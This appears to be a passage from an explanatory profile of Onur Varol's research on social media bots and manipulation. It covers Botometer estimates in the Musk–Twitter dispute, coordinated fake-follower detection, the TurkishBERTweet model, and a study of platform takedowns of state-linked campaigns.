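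Researchers have chosen very different thresholds. Keller and Klinger used 0.76. In Pew Research Center's *The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5*, the best threshold was under 0.5 for 100 hand-coded accounts and about 0.43 for another sample of 206. Among followers of the German parties, lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 would have raised the share of accounts classified as bots from 51.8% to 67%.

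Researchers can avoid this circularity by labeling a random sample of the population themselves, measuring how often the detector is wrong, and correcting the count. The true share of bots is the flagged share minus the false positive rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. For example, if a detector flags 10% of accounts, catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 8% of humans, the true share is 0.02/0.72, or just under 3%. The correction depends on accurate labels, and when bots are rare, a small error in the false positive rate changes the result greatly.

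### The Musk–Twitter dispute

In April 2022, Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion, but he soon put the deal on hold over the number of bots. Twitter estimated that 5% of its monetizable daily active users, the accounts that log in on a given day, were false or spam accounts. Musk said the share was much higher and later tried to withdraw, claiming that Twitter's figures were misleading. He completed the purchase on 27 October.

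In *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, Varol (2022) argued that people cannot compare bot counts without first establishing what a bot is, how many accounts exist, and how to identify potential risks. The paper appeared in a journal in 2023.

Varol points out that Twitter concentrated on harmful accounts, while Botometer looks for automation whatever its purpose. Another tool, Bot Sentinel, also tracks people who harass or deceive others. The two tools could therefore disagree, with only Bot Sentinel flagging an abusive person and only Botometer flagging an automated weather service. Varol proposes treating automation as a matter of degree and judging intent separately.

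The percentage of accounts that are bots depends on the total number of accounts counted. Twitter reported 237.8 million monetizable daily users in mid-2022, many of whom only read. Only Twitter knew how many accounts there were, and outside researchers mostly see those that post. If 12 million bots all posted, they would be about 5% of Twitter's daily users, but 12% of a hypothetical 100 million accounts that tweet. Neither figure would include dormant accounts that someone could activate later. Researchers can find some of these by tracing who follows whom, but not bots that never tweet and follow only one another.

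Varol then made a new estimate from an archive of tweets posted between June and August 2021. He used BotometerLite, a version of the detector that the Indiana group built for speed. It uses only an account's profile data, such as follower and tweet counts, and can process about 200 times as many accounts a day as version 4. Twitter attached a copy of the author's profile to each tweet, so BotometerLite can score an account as it was when it tweeted, even if Twitter has since deleted the account.

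| Accounts counted | Share of bots |
|---|---|
| Accounts that still existed in 2022, scored on their current profiles | 8.6% |
| Accounts scored on their profiles when they tweeted | about 16.6% |
| Existing and deleted accounts, with every deleted account counted as a bot | 19.9% |
| Active English-language accounts (the 2017 estimate) | 9–15% |
| Monetizable daily active users (Twitter's estimate) | 5% |

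Varol thought 8.6% might be an underestimate, because Twitter had since removed some bots, and 19.9% was probably an overestimate, because people also delete their own accounts. The 19.9% also seems slightly too high because it is the sum of 8.6% and the 11.3% of accounts that had disappeared. If 8.6% is a share of the surviving accounts only, the total should be about 18.9%.

The comparison shows how much a bot count can change with the choice of accounts, even with the same detector. It is weaker evidence of how many bots Twitter had. All three new estimates rely on BotometerLite and are subject to its errors, and Varol did not check a sample of the flagged accounts by hand. If BotometerLite wrongly flagged 8.6% of humans, it would have produced his lowest estimate even if Twitter had no bots. The difference between 8.6% and 16.6% is also hard to interpret. Deleted accounts may have included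 many bots, but the surviving accounts also had another year to tweet and gain followers, which could have lowered their scores.

Varol concluded that the 2017 estimate of 9–15% was still reasonable and suggested that Twitter's figure was lower because it included passive readers. The agreement with 2017 doesn't independently confirm that estimate, because the group had chosen BotometerLite's training data partly to make its results match Botometer's. His explanation of Twitter's figure is plausible, but testing it would have required the company's data.

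### Platforms, public scepticism and AI

Varol wants platforms to be vigilant, transparent and unbiased when dealing with threats to their users. Platforms can see IP addresses, login times and clicks, which are harder to fake than the activity visible through the API. He also wants them to look beyond accounts that are already causing harm. Companies sell old accounts that buyers can reuse in campaigns, and platforms rarely check whether an account has a new owner. Third-party apps are another risk. In 2017, attackers posted political messages from thousands of accounts, including those of Forbes and BBC America, allegedly by breaking into an app that the accounts' owners had authorised.

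Varol notes that Twitter itself helped developers build bots, but he argues that even harmless-looking bot networks deserve attention because their owners could put them to other uses. One such network was a large group of bots that only posted quotations from *Star Wars* novels.

In the 2022 paper, Varol supported Birdwatch, Twitter's system for letting users add notes to misleading tweets, though he acknowledged that researchers had found flaws in it. He suggested a similar system in which users would label bots, trolls and other deceptive accounts. This would give researchers more training data, but the labels could contain the same kinds of mistakes that Gallwitz and Kreil found in existing datasets.

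In his interview with Sabancı University, Varol said that automated fact-checking with machine learning was not yet mature. He praised the care and expertise of fact-checking organisations but advised readers to question their reports too, since the organisations cannot keep up with everything. He said people should develop their "suspicion muscles" and ask who benefits from a piece of disinformation.

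Varol's published comments show growing concern about generative AI. In November 2022 he wrote that AI-made profile pictures and realistic messages from conversational programs would intensify the arms race between bot makers and detectors, but that the technology had to improve somewhat before it became a real threat. He also expected AI to help defenders find automated accounts and coordinated campaigns. In a January 2024 chapter, he, Yang and colleagues cited evidence that bot operators had begun to use the latest AI tools, which made their accounts harder to detect. They called for research on technical defences and on the philosophical questions that arise when people share their sources of information with bots.

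### Botometer after the end of free Twitter data

In 2023, Musk ended free access to Twitter's API, which supplied Botometer's data. Researchers had to suspend or cancel many projects, including studies of the bots he had complained about. Yang and colleagues thought the European Union's Digital Services Act might help, because it requires large platforms to give researchers data, but they were unsure whether it would work in practice.

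The Indiana observatory, OSoMe, turned the Twitter tool into an archive called Botometer X. According to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, the archive returns stored BotometerLite scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. The scores therefore cannot reflect an account's later activity or a later change of owner. Users can still calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*.

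In October 2026, OSoMe (2026) introduced Botometer Blue, which scores accounts on Bluesky, a Twitter rival whose API lets the tool collect data. A model similar to the one for Twitter calculates the bot score from profile data. A separate "slop score" estimates how closely an account's recent posts resemble the output of AI-driven bots. OSoMe describes both scores as signals of automation, not definitive classifications.

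The slop score builds on *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026), which Varol did not co-write. Existing detectors of AI-written text often fail on real social media, mainly because researchers lack posts known to be written by a human or by AI. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore had language models impersonate real users and paired their messages with human ones, in several languages and from several platforms. OSoMe reports that detectors trained on these pairs outperformed existing ones on real-world data.

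## What does his laboratory at Sabancı University study?

Varol's laboratory, the VRL Lab, studies manipulation on social media, often in Turkish politics, and publishes datasets and software for other researchers. The lab says it analyses online behaviour "to improve individual well-being and address societal problems". It chose a name that sounds like "viral" because it wants to work across disciplines. Sabancı University lists Varol as a member of its computer science programme and an affiliate of its Center of Excellence in Data Analytics.

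Ali Najafi is first author of the group's papers on election data, a Turkish language model and a toolkit for comparing platforms. Nihat Muğurtay is first author of papers on international politics. Yasser Zouzou worked on fake followers, and Varol supervised Zouzou's master's thesis in data science on the subject, *Unsupervised Detection of Coordinated Fake Followers on Social Media* (2024).

TÜBİTAK, Türkiye's national research funding agency, paid for part of this work. According to IPIE, Varol received TÜBİTAK's National Leader Researcher Grant (2247-D) in 2022. The laboratory has since completed the project, which aimed to develop systems that detect coordination and automation on social networks.

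### The Secim2023 dataset

The laboratory collected Twitter data before, during and after the campaign for Türkiye's presidential and parliamentary elections of May 2023. It named the collection #Secim2023, after the Turkish word for election. *TurkishBERTweet* (Najafi and Varol, 2023) reports that the collection holds about 337 million tweets from July 2021 to June 2023. The laboratory also opened a website, Secim2023.biz, which Varol describes as an interactive platform for analysing Turkish elections.

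For *First public dataset to study 2023 Turkish general election*, Najafi, Muğurtay and colleagues (2024) began by collecting tweets that Twitter had labelled as mentioning political people and organisations. They found that the labels systematically favoured members of the government, so they added their own keywords and a list of politicians, which grew from 936 accounts to 1,589 as they included organisations and media outlets. They also recorded trending topics in 12 cities every ten minutes, much as Varol had done in the United States ten years earlier.

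The follower lists took longest to collect. Twitter's API returned 5,000 followers per request and allowed 15 requests every 15 minutes. At that rate, collecting the list for an account with 20 million followers takes almost three days. The team tried to collect all the lists again each month.

The paper mostly illustrates what researchers could do with the data. For example, politicians from the same party shared many followers, so a map of shared followers roughly reproduced the party system. Another analysis measured how old tweets were when people retweeted them. About 10% of retweets of Sinan Oğan, a presidential candidate, were of his older tweets. Oğan had opposed President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan but endorsed him in the second round, and users retweeted his old tweets to accuse him of hypocrisy.

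Najafi and colleagues also ran BotometerLite on the politicians' followers, and reported that bots usually made up more than half of the followers of the most popular accounts. Like the count of German party followers, this figure is doubtful because so many of the accounts were inactive, including almost 10 million that had never tweeted. The paper includes no hand-checked sample to separate bots from people who only read. Najafi and colleagues do not claim that the politicians bought the bots, since an opponent or a foreign government could also have sent them.

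Other researchers can use only part of the collection. Twitter's rules let the team publish the tweets' ID numbers but not the full tweets, so anyone who wants the text must download it again through the API. Deleted tweets cannot be recovered this way, and free access to the API ended soon after the elections. The laboratory shares more detailed data on request.

### Finding fake followers in groups

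People buy fake followers to make an account look popular. These followers are hard to detect one account at a time, because a fake follower that never tweets looks much like a real person who only reads. They look more suspicious as a group, such as when hundreds of accounts opened around the same date follow the same politician one after another. A *New York Times* investigation in 2018 found this pattern among followers sold in bulk, and Varol and Ismail Uluturk later found it among the followers of journalists.

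Zouzou and Varol (2024) turned the pattern into a detection method in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated fake-follower campaigns on social media*. The method is unsupervised, so it doesn't need accounts that people have already labelled as fake or real. This avoids the disputes over labels that have troubled Botometer, although the researchers still had to decide in advance what counts as suspicious.

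The method starts with a follower map, a graph with one point for each follower of an account. The horizontal axis shows the order in which followers arrived, and the vertical axis shows when each follower's account was created. On a normal map, the points spread fairly evenly from old accounts to new ones, with a denser band at the top for people who followed soon after joining Twitter. A batch of fake followers appears as a dense block.

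Twitter did not say when each person had followed, but the map allows an estimate. Nobody can follow before opening an account, so each person must have followed after every earlier follower's account was created. The newest creation date among that person's account and all earlier followers' accounts is therefore the earliest that person could have followed. For popular accounts, which constantly gain brand-new users as followers, this date is close to the actual one.

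To find the dense blocks automatically, the program moves a window along the order of arrival. For the Turkish data, the window covered 200 followers at a time. The program divides each window into bins by creation date and counts the followers in each bin. It then compares each count with the counts for the same creation dates in all the other windows:

A = (H − M + 1) / (IQR + 1)

H is the number of followers in the bin, and M is the median for that bin across all windows. IQR, the interquartile range, is the spread of the middle half of those counts. Suppose the median window contains four followers who joined Twitter in a certain period, and the interquartile range is three. A window with five such followers scores (5 − 4 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5, and one with 60 scores 14.25.

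Because the windows overlap, each follower falls into many of them. Its final score is the average of its scores in these windows, with more weight on those where it is near the centre. The method scores every account, but an account's score depends entirely on the accounts around it.

Zouzou and Varol had no reliable list of fake followers to test this on, so they made one. They took the follower lists of 2,834 users of Dribbble, a network for designers that probably has few fake followers, and planted artificial ones. Some of these imitated old accounts, created around the same time, that followed in a batch much later. Others followed almost as soon as they were created. By varying the size and spread of the batches, the researchers produced 55 versions of each list. They compared their method, called the sliding histogram, with four general algorithms for finding unusual data points.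 These are the averages for a window of 101 followers:

| Method | AUC | Planted accounts among the 50 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding histogram | 0.87 | 72% |
| ECOD | 0.70 | 21% |
| Gen2Out | 0.63 | 12% |
| Isolation forest | 0.62 | 7% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.51 | 46% |

The large lead is partly due to the test, since Zouzou and Varol designed the method around the two patterns they planted. General algorithms also tend to look for isolated points, whereas fake followers appear in groups. The result for the top 50 varied widely between lists, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

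They then applied the method to the followers of 1,318 Turkish politicians and media outlets from the Secim2023 data. Two people classified a selection of these followers by hand and got 93% and 98% of them right. The two agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.735, well above the 0.41 of the labellers in Varol's 2017 study. These figures probably do not all cover the same accounts, because two people with error rates of 7% and 2% should agree at least 91% of the time.

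The method can find suspicious followers that a bot score would miss. One of the accounts had a batch of suspicious followers that rarely posted and had high BotometerLite scores, so an ordinary detector would have caught them. Another had a batch that posted a lot and had low scores. Zouzou and Varol looked at a sample of these profiles and found that many had meaningless usernames, shared the same tweets and followed the same people.

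Many accounts in the second batch had also followed 12 other politicians or media outlets in the dataset. The accounts followed each one almost simultaneously, at various times between 2014 and 2016. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the method found the batch among one account's followers, and the same accounts also appeared together among the followers of others. It is clearer evidence of coordination than of automation, which Zouzou and Varol infer from the timing.

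The method fails when most of an account's followers are fake, because the median then reflects the fakes and they no longer stand out. A false alarm also seems possible when an election or crisis brings many people to Twitter at once and they all follow the same politician, since these real newcomers would resemble a batch of newly created fake accounts.

Zouzou and Varol draw no conclusion about who was responsible. A politician might have bought the followers, or the operators might have followed a well-known politician to make their accounts look real or to direct propaganda at that politician's audience. Many of the accounts were still active, so Twitter had apparently not caught them. The method needs only the order of followers and their creation dates. The researchers also tried it on Mastodon, a decentralised alternative to Twitter.

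### A language model for Turkish tweets

Researchers who study the content of hundreds of millions of tweets need software to classify them. BERTurk, the most popular model for Turkish, had been trained mainly on Wikipedia and other web text, while tweets are short, informal and full of hashtags and emojis. Turkish was the eleventh most used language on Twitter in 2020, but few labelled datasets existed for it.

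Najafi and Varol trained a language model, TurkishBERTweet, only on tweets. They released it in 2023 and described it in a journal article in 2024. The training data consisted of almost 894 million Turkish tweets collected over more than ten years. They removed retweets and very short posts, replaced usernames with a general marker, and turned each emoji into a Turkish description. During training, which took seven days, the model learned to predict hidden words in a text from the words on either side. It could then learn a specific task, such as recognising hate speech, from a few thousand labelled examples.

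When Najafi and Varol trained and tested the models on the same dataset, TurkishBERTweet did no better than BERTurk. With the best training method for both, BERTurk was slightly ahead on six of seven datasets, though most of the differences were small. A harder test was to classify tweets as positive, neutral or negative in a dataset that the models had not trained on. The scores are weighted F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result:

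| Dataset left out of training | TurkishBERTweet | BERTurk | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRLSentiment (political tweets) | 0.546 | 0.530 | 0.555 |
| Kemik-17bin | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.653 |
| Kemik-3000 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.637 |
| TSATweets | 0.594 | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| BOUN (mostly about universities) | 0.599 | 0.667 | 0.580 |

TurkishBERTweet beat BERTurk on four of the five datasets and was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had also trained for the task. None of the scores is high, and all three models scored about 0.55 on the political tweets, the kind the laboratory most needs to classify.

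TurkishBERTweet processed 1,000 tweets in 1.2 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for BERTurk. Part of this difference arose because Najafi and Varol padded every tweet to the maximum length each model accepts, which is longer for BERTurk. They estimated that classifying the whole Secim2023 collection with GPT-3.5 would have cost about $41,000 at 2023 prices. Their own model was free to download and let them keep the data in the laboratory. When they ran it on the collection, one of the most negative days was 6 February 2023, when earthquakes struck southern Türkiye and Syria.

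### How Twitter and Meta acted against governments

Governments also run covert campaigns on social media, and from 2018 Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook, published reports on the ones they removed. In *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media*, Muğurtay, Duygu and Varol (2024) used the reports up to 2022, when Musk bought Twitter, to study which countries the companies acted against. They included only campaigns that the companies had linked to a state. Twitter had removed campaigns from 22 countries and Meta from 48.

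The researchers compared these countries with the others in a set of 168, using a regression to estimate how each characteristic of a country changes the odds of a takedown. Less democratic countries were more likely to face one. A score 0.1 lower on a democracy index that runs from 0 to 1 was associated with odds about 26% higher for Meta and 45% higher for Twitter, after accounting for political stability, wealth, population and voting at the United Nations.

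They had also expected the companies to spare large and wealthy countries, which bring in more advertising revenue, but found no sign of this. Populous countries were more likely to face a takedown, perhaps because large states run more operations. Countries that voted with the United States at the UN were neither more nor less likely to face one overall.

Muğurtay and colleagues also tested whether the companies went easier on authoritarian countries that were politically close to the United States. They report modest support for this idea, but their coefficients indicate the opposite. The gap between authoritarian and democratic countries was wider among those that voted with the United States, so authoritarian countries in that group were more likely to face a takedown. The estimate is uncertain because few countries vote with the United States most of the time.

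The study measures what the companies reported, which may differ from what governments did. Muğurtay and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian states may run more operations, or that the companies may look for them there more often. Meta also removed networks that it linked to the United States and to the French military.

### Research since 2025

The loss of Twitter's data has pushed the laboratory towards other platforms. *Social Media Data Toolkit* (Najafi, Iannucci and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that converts data from different platforms into one format. The laboratory built it with researchers at Aalto University in Finland. The software sorts the data into communities, accounts, posts, actions and entities such as hashtags and links. A "retweet" on Twitter and a "ReTruth" on Truth Social both become a repost, so the same program can trace how a message spreads on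 either. Other concepts are harder to match. A Reddit community, for instance, works very differently from a Telegram channel.

The toolkit can also replace names and other personal details with codes before researchers share the data. This gives users limited protection if the text of a public post stays intact, because anyone can find the author by searching for the text. Other modules add information to accounts and posts, such as a bot score or an estimate of a message's toxicity.

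Varol's other recent publications are more varied. Sabancı University's March 2026 list, *Items where Author is "Varol, Onur"*, includes a 2025 *Political Psychology* article with Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yılmaz on conspiracy beliefs after the 2023 earthquakes. The article treats conspiracy theories as instruments of power. That year, Varol and four colleagues also presented a conference paper on modelling newspaper columnists with large language models, and Muğurtay led a paper on a dataset of diplomatic websites worldwide.

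Some of the work has little to do with manipulation. Varol co-wrote a 2025 article on software that finds the names of people, places and other entities in cultural archives and links them in a network. He has also continued to work with Barabási, and in 2024 the two published a paper with Xiangyi Meng on scientific influence that citation counts miss.

The laboratory has two newer projects on politics and online harm. One, which TÜBİTAK is funding through its 1001 programme, examines why people follow political leaders on social networks and how those leaders set the agenda. The Secim2023 data left the first question open, since a list of followers does not distinguish supporters from critics or the merely curious.

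The other project is ECLIPSE, a European effort against hate speech and disinformation that runs from September 2025 to August 2028. VUB's *ECLIPSE* lists a budget of €2,999,980. Fondazione Bruno Kessler, the research foundation that coordinates the project, describes plans in *ECLIPSE* (2025) for software that analyses harmful content and helps to write replies to it, and for training that uses games and digital storytelling. The partners will test these in several countries, including Türkiye, according to CORDIS's *Fighting hate and falsehoods*, the EU's record of the project.

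VUB-HALL, the Brussels research group handling the project's legal and ethical work, lists Sabancı University among the 22 partners but does not describe its tasks. The partners also include the Italian interior ministry, a British police force and the Governorship of Ankara. Their involvement could help the tools reach people who deal with hate speech in practice. It also makes defining disinformation delicate, since governments spread it too, and the state-linked operations removed by Twitter that Muğurtay and colleagues studied include some linked to Türkiye. Northumbria University's *ECLIPSE* says that Northumbria is leading the work on definitions.
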